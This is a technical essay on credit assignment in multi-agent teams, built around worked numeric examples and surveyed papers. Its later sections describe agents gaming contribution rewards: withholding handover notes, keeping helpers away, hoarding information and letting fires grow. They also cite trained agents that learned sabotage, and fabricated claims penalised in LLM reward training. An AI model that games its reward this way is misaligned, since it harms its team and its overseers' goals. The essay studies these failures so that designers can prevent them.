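*Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies groups whose members join one at a time and must divide each increase in value immediately. It proves that order-based credit never rewards delay if and only if the value function is submodular, meaning that an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it.

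The proof compares two moments at which agent i could join. If it joins a group S immediately, its credit is v(S∪{i}) − v(S). If it waits for agent j to join first, its credit is v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}). Submodularity means that the first amount is at least as large as the second for every S, i and j.

Many teams contain both substitutes and complements, so one agent can have reasons both to wait and to rush. In an example from the paper, A, B and C produce 3, 2 and 1 points alone. A and B together produce 4, A and C produce 5, B and C produce 3, and all three produce 6. A gets 3 points if it arrives first, 2 if only B is there before it, and 4 if only C is. A therefore does best by arriving after C but before B.

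In prediction markets, the credit traders get for information depends on the order in which they reveal it. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) analyses markets in which traders take turns updating a shared forecast, and each is paid according to how much their update improved it. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins landed on the same side, and each of two traders has seen a different coin. If the first trader reveals how their coin landed, the probability of a match is still 50%, so they earn nothing. The second trader can then move the forecast to certainty and collect the whole payment. If both traders had seen the same coin, and that coin alone settled the question, the first to reveal it would collect the whole payment.

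Chen and Waggoner proved a general version of this. In every equilibrium, traders reveal their information immediately if it consists of substitutes, in a strict sense that Chen and Waggoner define, and delay as long as possible if it consists of complements. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes a simple case in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If their information is complementary, there is an equilibrium in which Alice withholds hers until Bob has revealed his.

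Delay does less damage in these markets than in the 12-point task. A trader loses nothing by waiting until the last opportunity to reveal its information, but an agent that starts a complementary task loses 4 points of effort, so it may never start. A designer cannot count on removing the delay by changing how the market scores forecasts, because Chen and Waggoner found that it is not always possible to design a decision problem for which a given set of signals are substitutes.

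### Giving credit to agents that went first

Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule for tasks that either succeed or fail. When the task first succeeds, an agent is "critical" if the group so far would fail without it. Their rule, Rewarding the First Critical Player, gives all the credit to the first critical agent to arrive, whereas order-based credit gives it all to the last. Under their rule, two agents that are complements have no reason to wait for each other. If the order of arrival is random, each agent still receives its Shapley value on average.

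This repair assumes that joining takes no effort. If the effort counts as a loss of 4 for each agent, the first would get 12 − 4 = 8 if the second finished the job, but the second would get −4 for finishing it. The second agent would therefore refuse, and the first, anticipating this, would stay idle. The rule has moved the loss from the first agent to the second, and the task still doesn't start. Both agents will work only if each gets credit of at least 4.

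Later proposals spread the credit more widely. In *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025) object that an important player can receive nothing under the earlier rule. Their alternative, Egalitarian Value-Sharing, would give two complementary agents 6 points each, or 2 after subtracting effort, which is enough for both to work. In *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) drop the requirement that credits average out to the Shapley value and look for rules that encourage agents to participate as well as to arrive early.

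Splitting the reward equally between critical agents would give agents another reason to wait. Suppose a 12-point task needs A, B and either C or D. C and A arrive first, and B then completes the task. All three are critical, so each gets 4 points. If B instead waits for D to arrive before completing the task, C is no longer critical because D could take its place, so A and B get 6 points each. Under Egalitarian Value-Sharing, B still gets 4 points if it waits and A gets the other 8, so B gains nothing by waiting.

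For some teams, no rule can at once reward early arrival, never take back credit and match the Shapley value on average. For example, suppose a planner can complete a 12-point task with either of two coders. The Shapley values are 8 for the planner and 2 for each coder.

In four of the six possible orders, the planner and one coder arrive before the other coder and complete the task. The rule can't depend on whether anyone else will arrive, so it must treat them as a complete team of two complements. The planner's share must therefore average 6 across these four orders. To average 8 across all six, the planner must receive the full 12 in the two orders where it arrives last. But it would then wait unless it received at least as much for arriving earlier, so its share in the other four orders would also have to be 12, which contradicts the average of 6.

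Ge and colleagues proved that their rule fails whenever an agent that achieves nothing alone can become the only critical member of some group, and that no other rule with the same properties can succeed in those cases. This situation seems likely to arise in AI teams with one specialised agent and several interchangeable workers. Such a team might have to give up exact Shapley shares to keep the specialist from waiting.

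### Donors who wait

In Nuño Sempere's example, one donor waits, gives second and claims the project's whole value. This donor is assigning credit by the order of the donations. Marginal contribution calculated at the end would credit each donor with the full value, regardless of who gave first.

Sempere also imagines a case where the credit goes to whoever acted last, although the contributions are the same in either order. A government builds vaccination facilities that few people use, then a charity sends out reminders and more people get vaccinated. People may be tempted to give the charity all the credit for the increase. If the charity had been ready to send reminders before the government built the facilities, they might just as easily credit the government.

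Defenders of counterfactual reasoning can reply that the first donor should count the responses to its gift. If the second donor gives only because the first did, the project would not exist without the first gift, so the first donor's impact includes the whole project. Persuasion counts in the same way. In the earlier button example, if Bob persuades Alice to switch from red to green and then presses green himself, he raises the total from three chickens to four. Alice and Bob could also calculate their impact as a group.

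These replies rely on correct predictions, because a donor who wrongly expects others to follow may put $1,000 into a project that never happens.

A case from 2014 shows another reason to wait. A donor told GiveWell, which recommends charities, that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive up to $6 million, while the donor preferred a limit of $8 million. If GiveWell took the planned gift into account, it would recommend little or no further giving, and SCI would end up with about $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, GiveWell would have recommended $1 million more, and SCI would have received about $7 million.

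The donor had a reason to wait, even though the donations were substitutes up to GiveWell's limit. The donor wanted SCI to have more money, and an early announcement would have led GiveWell to direct other people's money elsewhere. Order-based credit instead makes agents rush when their contributions are substitutes. The donor's situation is closer to one with a shared reward, where each agent prefers that the other does the replaceable work.

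Sempere proposes crediting each party, GiveWell and the donor, with what it could achieve alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. This is the Shapley value for two parties.

Calculating these credits requires knowing what the donor would have done without GiveWell's research and where any displaced money would go. GiveWell and the donor also disagreed about the value of further donations to SCI, so they had no single value function to divide. Agents that share one team result do not disagree in this way, but they can still have reasons to hide their plans.

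### Credit based on expected results

A learned value estimate can give the first agent credit for the responses to its work. It uses the team's expected final result, given everything the agents have done, instead of the value achieved so far. An agent's credit is the change in that expected result when it acts.

Suppose the 12-point task needs both agents. A starts with probability p, and if it does, B finishes with probability q. The expected result is 12pq before anyone acts, 12q after A has worked and 12 after B has finished. The credits are therefore

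$$\text{A: }12q(1-p),\qquad \text{B: }12(1-q).$$

If p is 1/2 and B finishes only 10% of the time, A gets 0.6 points for starting and B gets 10.8 for finishing. If B finishes 90% of the time, A gets 5.4 and B gets 1.2. As B becomes more reliable, most of the credit moves to A, the agent that went first.

B still has a reason to finish when finishing earns it almost no credit. If B doesn't finish, the expected result drops from 12q to zero and B's credit is −12q, so finishing always earns B 12 points more than not finishing. Starting earns A 12q more than not starting, which exceeds its effort of 4 when q is above 1/3. The deadlock can therefore end once B is reliable enough, but a team in which B rarely follows may remain stuck.

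With substitutes, a learned estimate removes the incentive to rush but restores the incentive to wait. Suppose B does the job with probability r if A doesn't. By working, A raises the expected result by only 12(1 − r), which is less than its effort when r is above 2/3. A shared reward creates the same incentives, because an accurate estimate only subtracts a baseline that depends on earlier actions and that the agent can't change.

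*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of credit to train teams whose agents act in a fixed order. It extends Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility to agents that can see what earlier agents did. COSAC fits a model that predicts the team's reward from the agents' actions, then samples how later agents would respond to the action an agent took and to alternative actions. The credit combines the action's direct effect on the predicted reward with its indirect effect through later agents. Sampling these responses requires running the agents again, but not scoring any new results.

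The basic reward model adds up a separate term for each agent's action, so it is a poor fit when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a game in which two agents each choose one of four actions. The team gets +1 if the choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise, so neither choice has any value by itself. The basic model explained 18% of the variation in rewards it had not seen, and a model with terms for pairs of actions explained 64%. Regret, a measure of the team's shortfall during training, was 0.084 with the pair terms and 0.144 with the basic model, which did worse than a shared reward with no individual credit (0.104).

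In other simulated teams, the benefit of COSAC depended on team size. With two agents, average regret was slightly higher under COSAC than under a shared reward (0.125 compared with 0.116), but with ten agents it was lower (0.102 compared with 0.125). Including the indirect effect helped when later agents' choices depended strongly on earlier ones. Otherwise, a version without it did equally well or slightly better.

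The researchers also trained teams of small language models. In one experiment, four agents answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier agents' reasoning. When the reward depended on agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared reward. In a second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short Python programs, and the team's reward was the fraction of unit tests that the final program passed. COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61% compared with a shared reward.

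The coding result is based on only ten tasks, and one of them accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The overall difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the result is mainly evidence that COSAC can speed up learning.

### The hidden-gifts experiments

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task in which one agent has to act first before its partner can do anything useful. Two agents share a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get another point if both doors open. To earn the extra point, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the nine squares around them, and one that finds the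 key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it, so dropping the key is a "hidden gift".

The researchers tested nine algorithms, including two versions of PPO, a simpler policy-gradient method in which each agent learns separately, COMA, and three methods that combine the agents' learned values into a team value. After training with any of the nine, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some learned to open their own door but then almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with the methods that combine values either held the key or avoided it.

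COMA failed even though, in theory, its counterfactual baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Its agents occasionally dropped the key, but training became unstable, and the researchers attribute the collapse to the baseline. The baseline's theoretical guarantee may be of little use if the learned estimates are poor or the agents rarely succeed.

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped the simpler policy-gradient agents, probably because they could then connect dropping the key with the later reward. COMA and the other multi-agent methods tested still failed with this information.

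Even the successful agents were erratic. The reward for opening both doors depends on the partner's behaviour, which changes as the partner learns, so Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy update. A version of this correction that uses only the agent's own policy gave the most stable results. It was more reliable than LOLA, an established method that explicitly models how the partner learns, but it requires the designer to separate the individual reward from the collective one.

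Changes to the reward had mixed effects on the policy-gradient agents with action records. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made them learn faster, as one would expect from rewarding the first move directly. A penalty for continuing to hold the key made them avoid the key altogether. Removing the collective reward eliminated joint success, and removing the individual rewards severely reduced it.

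The agents also did better when the order of moves was predictable. In the standard version, the same agent moves first at every step. Joint success fell greatly when the first mover alternated between episodes, and almost disappeared when the first mover was chosen at random. The researchers suggest this happened because the agents could no longer predict which of them would reach the key first.

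In this task, both agents get the same reward when both doors open, whoever opened the last one, so an agent gains nothing by keeping the only key while it waits for a better position. A better explanation for the failures is that agents struggle to learn that dropping the key leads to a reward much later.

Neither the hidden-gifts experiments nor COSAC shows trained agents delaying to become pivotal. Acting last earns no extra credit in the hidden-gifts key task, and COSAC's agents cannot change their order. A direct test would give agents credit based on the order in which they act and let them choose when to act. The theory predicts that agents would wait if their actions were complements and rush if they were substitutes. Training the agents in the complements case on a shared reward as well would help separate strategic delay from a failure to learn, because neither agent gains by going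 last under that reward.

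## When an agent can change the counterfactual it is measured against

An agent can increase its difference reward either by improving the team's result or by lowering the baseline. The proof that such rewards preserve the team's goal assumes that the agent cannot affect its baseline. In tasks with several steps, the agent often can, because its early actions change what its teammates could later achieve without it. The agent can then gain by making itself harder to replace, even if the team does worse.

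### Withholding the handover notes

Suppose agents A and B are working on a task that needs both of them and would earn the team 12 points. Early on, A can write handover notes that explain its part of the work. The notes would raise the team's result to 13 points and let B reach 10 points alone if A then stopped working. We ignore the effort of writing them.

A's credit depends on when the counterfactual removes A:

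| | A withholds the notes | A leaves the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Team's result | 12 | 13 |
| Result without A's later work | 0 | 10 |
| A's credit if only its later work is removed | 12 | 3 |
| Result without A from the start | 0 | 0 |
| A's credit if it is removed from the start | 12 | 13 |

If the counterfactual removes only A's later work, B still has the notes and reaches 10 points alone. Leaving the notes reduces A's credit from 12 to 3, so A does better by withholding them, which lowers the team's score by a point. If the counterfactual removes A from the start, B never receives the notes and the baseline is zero whatever A does. Leaving the notes then raises both A's credit and the team's score from 12 to 13.

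When an agent changes its action, its credit changes by ΔG − ΔB, the change in the result minus the change in the baseline. The agent therefore benefits only when ΔG is larger than ΔB, even though any positive ΔG helps the team. The notes raise the baseline by 10 points, so A would withhold them even if they added 9 points to the team's result.

Whether training creates this incentive depends on how the algorithm uses the credit. If A leaves notes half the time, COMA's baseline for that decision is the average result, 12.5. Leaving notes therefore gets a credit of 0.5, and withholding them gets −0.5. The notes may reduce the credit for A's later work, but COMA does not count that reduction against the decision to write them.

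The problem arises when an algorithm adds an agent's later difference rewards to the score of its earlier actions, because those actions can change the later baselines. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* trains its agents this way, adding up their credit for the burning they prevent at each step. In principle, a crew could gain by letting a fire grow so that it has more burning to prevent later.

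### Other ways to lower the baseline

An agent can also make itself harder to replace by choosing certain tasks or turning helpers away. Suppose a team has time for only one of two jobs. Agent A could score 12 on the first job, where a backup agent would score 9. A could score 8 on the second, which nobody else can do. Or suppose A is already doing a 12-point job that would fail without it, and a helper offers to join. Together they would score 14, and the helper could score 8 alone.

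| A's choice | Team's result | Baseline | A's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job that has a backup | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Do the job that only A can do | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Let the helper join | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Keep the helper away | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In both cases, A earns more credit from the choice that is worse for the team. The incentive in the first case disappears if the counterfactual removes A before it chooses a job. The backup would then do the first job, so the baseline is 9 whichever job A chooses, and A's credit is 3 for the first job and −1 for the second.

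An agent can also make its teammates more dependent on it by keeping information private. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that even small gaps between individual and team goals can lead well-informed agents to hoard information. Its example is a drone rewarded for efficient local plans while its teammates make poor decisions based on outdated information. That drone has little reason to share what it knows, and an agent rewarded for its contribution can have a reason not to share, because informed teammates need it less.

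### Removing everything the agent has affected

The version of the wonderful life utility for tasks that unfold over time avoids this problem by setting everything the agent could have influenced to a fixed value. Wolpert and Tumer call this the agent's effect set, and it includes other agents' later states as well as its own. In symbols, the reward is

$$\mathrm{WLU}_i(\zeta)=G(\zeta)-G\bigl(\mathrm{CL}_{E_i}(\zeta)\bigr).$$

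Here ζ is the full history, Eᵢ is agent i's effect set, and CL replaces everything in that set with the fixed value. If two histories differ only because of the agent's choice, they differ only inside its effect set. CL therefore makes them identical, so the agent cannot change the baseline.

In the handover example, A's effect set includes the notes, A's later work and everything B might do differently after reading the notes. The method removes B's later work too, even if B could have achieved something without A. If B could have scored 4 points with no help, removing A from the start would give a baseline of 4, so A's credit for leaving the notes would be 9. The effect-set baseline would still be zero, so A's credit would be 13. Under both methods, A would get one point more for leaving the notes than for withholding them.

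The effect-set baseline does not estimate what would have happened without the agent, and Wolpert and Tumer point out that the altered history need not be possible. The hard part is identifying the effect set, which includes effects that didn't occur in the run being scored.

Wolpert and Tumer prove that any set containing the full effect set also preserves the incentives, but including too much makes learning harder. If the set covers everything after the start of the task, the baseline is a constant and the agent is again learning from a noisy shared reward. This seems likely in a team of language models that read each other's messages, because one agent's first message can influence almost everything that follows.

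Wolpert and Tumer also suggest guessing the effect set, or estimating it from correlations while the system runs. They argue that in many systems an agent mainly affects its own future state, so a designer could remove only that. In a simulated network, they compared routers that learned using a guessed effect set with routers that always knew the shortest path for each packet. The learning routers moved more data, even though they knew less about the network's current state. The experiment shows that a guess can be good enough in such a system. But in the handover example, removing only A's own states would leave B's use of the notes in the baseline, and A would again have a reason to withhold them.

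### Donors who want to make a difference

Economists have studied the same incentive in charitable giving. *A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) describes an "impact philanthropist" as someone who wants to personally make a difference. Other people's gifts can make such a donor less satisfied. Suppose the first gift to a clinic does 10 units of good and a second gift does 6. A donor who gives alone has an impact of 10. If somebody else gives too, the clinic does 16 units of good, but each donor's marginal contribution is only 6.

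A donor who cared only about the clinic's results would welcome the second gift. Duncan finds that cooperation among impact philanthropists can reduce total giving, and that these donors can disagree with the charity about how to use a gift. The charity prefers to spread it across many goods, while the donor prefers to target a specific one.

Prendergast (2019), in *Making a Difference*, asks how an organisation should behave if its donors think this way. In the basic model, each donor funds one project. A limited number of projects have a high value, and plenty have a lower value ℓ. People donate if the expected value of one more donation exceeds their personal cost of giving. The organisation wants to maximise the total value of the projects it completes, but it does not know exactly how many donations it will receive. It first announces the order in which it will carry out the projects.

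Doing the best projects first protects them if donations fall short. But donors then expect an extra donation to fund a low-value project, so fewer people give. Prendergast's first proposition says that the organisation should put its high-value projects at the positions x where

$$\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)+\alpha\,\ell f(x)$$

is largest. The first term is the probability that the organisation receives enough donations to reach position x. In the second, f(x) measures how likely position x is to be the last one funded, and α is the number of extra donors who respond to a small increase in their expected impact. The organisation does its best projects first only if α is small enough. Otherwise, it puts them further down the list, so that donors believe that their gift might decide whether an important project happens. As α grows, the probability that a high-value project gets done falls towards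 one half.

Prendergast gives the Archdiocese of Chicago as a real example. Parishes raise money in an annual campaign, and donors prefer their gifts to stay in the parish. The archdiocese takes everything up to a set amount and lets the parish keep the rest, so the use donors prefer is funded last.

In the rest of the model, the organisation cannot commit to an order for its projects. Donors know that it will do its best projects first, so it has to make its last projects more valuable in some other way. If all projects start out equally valuable, the organisation spreads its investment equally across every project it carries out (Prendergast's second proposition).

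For example, suppose every project starts with a value of 2, the organisation has 15 points of improvements to distribute, and the number of donors equals the value of the last project funded. If the organisation could make a binding promise to do one project last, it could put all 15 points into that project and attract 17 donors. Without the promise, donors know the organisation would do the improved project first, so they expect to fund a project worth 2 and only two people give. Adding 3 points to each of five projects instead makes every project worth 5 and attracts five donors.

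The third proposition covers investments that do more for better projects. The organisation would normally put everything into its best one, but improving that project does not attract donors, since it will happen anyway. Let v₁ be the value of the best project, v* the value of the last project funded before any investment, and b the drop in value from each project to the next. The organisation invests at least partly in its worst viable projects if

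$$v_1\le v^*+\frac{\alpha v^{*2}}{\alpha+b}.$$

If α and b are both 1 and the last project is worth 4, this holds whenever the best project is worth 12 or less. Depending on its budget, the organisation may invest only in projects near the bottom of its list.

According to the fourth proposition, it can also help if an organisation does not know which of its projects are best. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects are worth 10 and the rest are worth 2. An organisation that can identify the good ones funds them first, so its twenty-first donor funds a project worth 2. If it cannot tell them apart, every donor funds a project with an expected value of 3.6. The less informed organisation can therefore attract more donors and, if donors are responsive enough, do more good overall.

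These are theoretical results. Prendergast cites evidence that donors care about their marginal impact and believe that charities have diminishing returns, but calls the evidence on whether donors favour more efficient charities inconclusive. The organisation in the model is doing the best it can given donors who want to be pivotal. A designer whose agents choose their own tasks and care about their marginal impact could face the same trade-off between doing the important work first and attracting agents to it.

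### Manheim on antisocial counterfactuals

David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, have a similar problem. They often judge a donation by what would have happened without it, and many prefer that people outside the movement pay for a project because this leaves more of the movement's money for other things. Manheim also criticises GiveWell for discounting its own grants when other funders would respond by giving less. He thinks groups with a shared goal should maximise the total good done, whoever gets the credit.

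Manheim's main example is the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Several teams succeeded at around the same time, so each appears to have made little difference. Estimating each team's impact in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the probability that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. The three teams' probabilities add up to 37.5%, but the probability of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. He worries that if a vaccine were worth only three times the cost of an attempt, this reasoning would lead funders to support none of the teams.

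In a comment on the essay, Toby replied that 12.5% is the right figure only if the other two teams will definitely try. If everyone uses it to justify staying out, the assumption behind it is false. Manheim's numbers support this. With a vaccine worth three times the cost of an attempt, one team has an expected net value of 0.5 times that cost, two teams together have 0.25, and three have −0.375. Funding no teams is a mistake, but funding all three would be worse. A funder who knew what other teams were doing would correctly support one team if no others were trying and stay out if one already was.

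Manheim had recommended Shapley values as an alternative. Toby gave the example of a vaccine worth 8, where each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with three. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that each of three teams has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs. This is positive, so all three would join if they decided by Shapley value. The third team's marginal contribution is only 1, less than the 2 its attempt would cost, so deciding by marginal contribution would correctly keep it out.

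Toby suggested that teams with the same goal could agree on how many should try. Manheim answered that agreement isn't always possible, and that a large funder cannot treat other people's decisions as fixed, because in later years those people will respond to its choices. Others argued that people can use Shapley values to assign credit but should not use them to make decisions, and that funders should predict each other's responses better. Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but objected that telling people to model counterfactuals better does not show them how to cooperate.

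The vaccine example is a problem of prediction, since no team is trying to lower its baseline. The preference for other people's money is closer to the handover problem, but it need not be antisocial. A funder that cares about the total good done can use counterfactuals to decide where its money will help most, and still be pleased if another funder funds the work first. A funder that wants to have made the difference itself has an incentive to keep others away.

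### Evidence from trained agents

No published experiment appears to show agents learning to lower their own baseline under a contribution reward. The closest evidence is from research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, where some training methods reward an agent for the difference between two results.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to work with many kinds of teammates. To find the agent's weaknesses, it generates teammates that maximise the agent's regret, which is the teammate's result with its best possible partner minus its result with the agent. A useful teammate would follow a reasonable strategy that the agent has not yet learned, but a teammate can also increase regret by ruining its result with the agent.

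Wang and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds. The players earn a point when they both choose H or both choose T, and either can choose a sabotage action that loses a point and ends the game. When the final teammate's reward was based on regret over the whole game, it was almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 situations in which the game could still continue. ROTATE's version measures regret from every situation reached in training and adds a reward for doing well with the best partner from there. With this version, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all 341 situations.

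Earlier work found similar behaviour. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), agents trained to do well with their usual partner and badly with others learned a "handshake" to recognise whom they were playing with. If the partner failed the handshake, the agents sabotaged the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of it. The paper proposed a method that makes it harder for agents to tell which kind of partner they have. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) still found sabotage with that method in one layout of the cooking game Overcooked. Its own method kept scores with unfamiliar partners high.

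The researchers rewarded these agents for poor results with certain partners, which gave them a more direct reason for sabotage than a contribution reward would. The experiments still show that training can find ways to lower a subtracted term when the agent can affect it. This makes baseline manipulation under contribution rewards more plausible, but does not confirm that it happens.

In the wildfire benchmark, agents could have manipulated a contribution reward by letting fires grow, but on balance they did not. Across eight training runs, the average burn score, which is lower when less of the map burns, was 20.9% with difference rewards and 26.6% with a shared reward. On one fire selected in advance, crews with difference rewards put the fire out at step 69, which ended their own chances to earn more credit, while with the shared reward the fire spread until the episode ended at step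 100. These scores don't rule out milder manipulation, but any harm it did was smaller than the benefit of the more precise reward.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest solution is to set the baseline before the task begins and keep it fixed. If the designer always subtracts 3 points, A's credit in the handover example is 9 without the notes and 10 with them. But subtracting a fixed number leaves the reward as noisy as a shared reward. The designer also has to avoid updating the number based on the team's recent results, since an agent that plans ahead could then gain by keeping those results low.

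Removing the agent from the start keeps the baseline informative. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this for a pair of language models, a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. To measure the Thinker's contribution, they have the Solver answer again from the original question alone. The Thinker cannot change this baseline through what it writes. The method requires extra runs and grading, and it doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no final answer. Li and colleagues therefore give the Solver a reward that combines the pair's result with the result the Solver gets alone.

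Replaying a long task is harder, because chance events can affect the result more than the agent does. In the wildfire simulator, an agent's credit for a single step had 934 times the variance when the two versions of the step used different random events instead of the same ones. With fires replayed to the end, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank one agent's actions reliably. Replaying only one step is more precise but misses later benefits, so an agent that clears a strip of ground gets no credit if the strip stops a fire several steps later.

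A designer can also reward an agent directly for enabling others. In the handover example, leaving the notes reduces A's credit by 9, so A needs a bonus of more than 9 points to prefer leaving them. If the bonus equals the full increase in what B can achieve alone, A receives 3 + 10 = 13. This is the same credit as removing A from the start would give, because the bonus cancels the change in the baseline:

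$$\bigl[G-B_{\text{with notes}}\bigr]+\bigl[B_{\text{with notes}}-B_{\text{without notes}}\bigr]=G-B_{\text{without notes}}.$$

A larger bonus could lead A to write notes even when they lower the team's result. To calculate the right bonus, the designer still has to estimate the original counterfactual, which is what B would have achieved without the notes.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, made such a reward computable by training agents on a simple task. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to choose the option with the highest total. A program calculates the probability each agent should assign to the correct option, given the ratings it has seen. The reward for sharing a rating is based on how much it increases these probabilities for the other agents, measured in bits. For example,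 raising the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates is worth two bits, while repeating something everyone already knows is worth nothing. Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and using the answers.

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. All three did better on every task than their starting versions, and they shared more of their private information. Their combined scores were also higher than those of models trained on the team's final result in the same environment.

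This reward needed several safeguards. An agent could invent a rating that happened to point to the right answer, so Chen and colleagues gave no positive reward for claims the agent had no evidence for, and they penalised fabrication. They also deducted a small amount for each rating an agent reported, to discourage repetition. Even so, an agent can earn a reward for making its teammates more certain of an answer the team would have chosen anyway. The calculation also relies on a table of every rating and who has seen it, which a designer would rarely have for something like handover notes.

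## Shapley shares: duplicated work, effort and stable outcomes

A designer who has only the team's result to divide can always reward agents with their Shapley shares, but not always with their marginal contributions. Like any budget-balanced rule, however, the Shapley rule divides a task's whole value among the agents that worked on it, even if the task didn't need them all. This can draw agents to work that others are already doing.

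### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents each choose between task A, worth 12 points, and task B, worth 5. A second agent on the same task adds nothing. We leave effort aside for now.

| Choices | Team's result | Shapley shares | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 17 | 12, 5 | 12, 5 |
| Both choose B | 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

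Under Shapley shares, an agent whose partner has chosen A gets 6 by also choosing A and only 5 by choosing B. If its partner has chosen B, it gets 12 by choosing A and 2.5 by choosing B. A is better either way, so both choose A and the team gets 12. Under marginal contributions, two agents on A both get nothing, so one of them moves to B and the team gets 17.

The loss can be larger in bigger teams. Suppose n agents all work on a task worth V that needs only one of them, while n − 1 other tasks are each worth slightly less than V/n. No agent switches, because each agent's share of the first task is V/n. The team gets V, but with one agent on each task it would get almost 2V − V/n, which is nearly twice as much for a large team.

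These examples contradict the claim in Sempere's essay that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar also get the most total value for their money. The essay's informal argument treats each dollar as an agent and allocates dollars to projects in order of Shapley value per dollar. But when dollars are substitutes, that figure includes credit for what other dollars would have achieved anyway. If the two agents above are dollars, the Shapley value per dollar is 6 points for A and 5 for B, yet the second dollar adds nothing to A. The claim holds in the essay's example of 20 people, where the joint project needs everyone and gives each person a Shapley value of 5, less than the 10 each could produce alone.

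Equal shares can also break up a joint project that is worth doing. Suppose Alice and Bob can complete a project worth 12 points together. Working separately, Alice could produce 7 points and Bob 2. The joint project is worth more than the 9 points they would produce separately, but Alice's share of it is only 6, so she leaves.

One reply is to treat other agents' earlier choices as fixed. If one agent is committed to A, the other's Shapley value is zero for joining A and 5 for doing B. This gives the right answer, but only because the Shapley value then equals the agent's marginal contribution.

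A better defence applies the Shapley value to agreements. Let v(S) be the most that a group S could achieve. Each agent could get 12 alone, and together they could get 17, so each has a Shapley value of 8.5. The agent on A passes 3.5 of its 12 points to the agent on B, so both get 8.5 instead of the 6 each would get if both chose A. In the joint project, Alice would get 8.5 and Bob 3.5, so Alice would stay. Sempere's claim is therefore reasonable for agents that can make binding agreements, but it fails when they choose separately and the rule divides whatever results.

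### Work that takes more effort than it is worth

Budget balance protects a team from spending more effort on a task than the task is worth. Suppose a 12-point task needs both agents, and each has to spend 7 points of effort. Under marginal contributions, each agent nets 12 − 7 = 5 if both work, so neither wants to stop, even though their combined effort is 14 points. Under Shapley shares, each would net 6 − 7 = −1 and would rather stay idle.

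This is consistent with the proof that marginal contributions preserve the team's goal. If both agents are working, one that stops loses the team 12 points and saves only 7 in effort. The team would do better if both stayed idle, but neither agent can bring that about alone. Subtracting effort from the team's result doesn't solve this problem. The result would be −2 with both agents working and −7 with only one, so each agent's marginal contribution would still be 5.

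No budget-balanced rule can sustain work like this. If every agent's share covers its own effort, then the shares together, which equal the result, cover everyone's effort. But equal shares can also prevent work that is worthwhile:

| Effort of the two agents | Team's result minus effort | Marginal contributions sustain the work | Shapley shares sustain the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
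| 7 and 7 | −2 | Yes | No |
| 7 and 1 | 4 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the agent with the harder job would get 6 points for a job that takes 7 points of effort, so it refuses. The other agent would have gained 5 points and could have given up some of them to cover the 1-point loss, but the rule includes no such transfer.

When agents are substitutes, budget balance does little to limit waste. Suppose many agents are available, and any one of them can do a 12-point task alone with 1 point of effort. Under Shapley shares, an agent gains by joining as long as its share is above 1, so 11 agents join and each gets 12/11. Together they spend 11 points of effort, leaving the team a net gain of 1 point, compared with 11 if a single agent had done the task. Under marginal contributions, a second agent would get nothing for its effort and would stay out.

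### Splitting one agent into several

An agent that can copy itself might raise its credit without doing more useful work. Suppose A and B face the 12-point task, and A can become two agents in one of two ways. It can add a spare copy, so that either copy can do everything A could, or it can split its work in two, so that A's side succeeds only if both agents are present. The table shows the total credit that A and its copies receive.

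| Task and rule | A is one agent | A adds a spare copy | A divides its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, Shapley shares | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Substitutes, marginal contributions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complements, Shapley shares | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Complements, marginal contributions | 12 | 0 | 24 |

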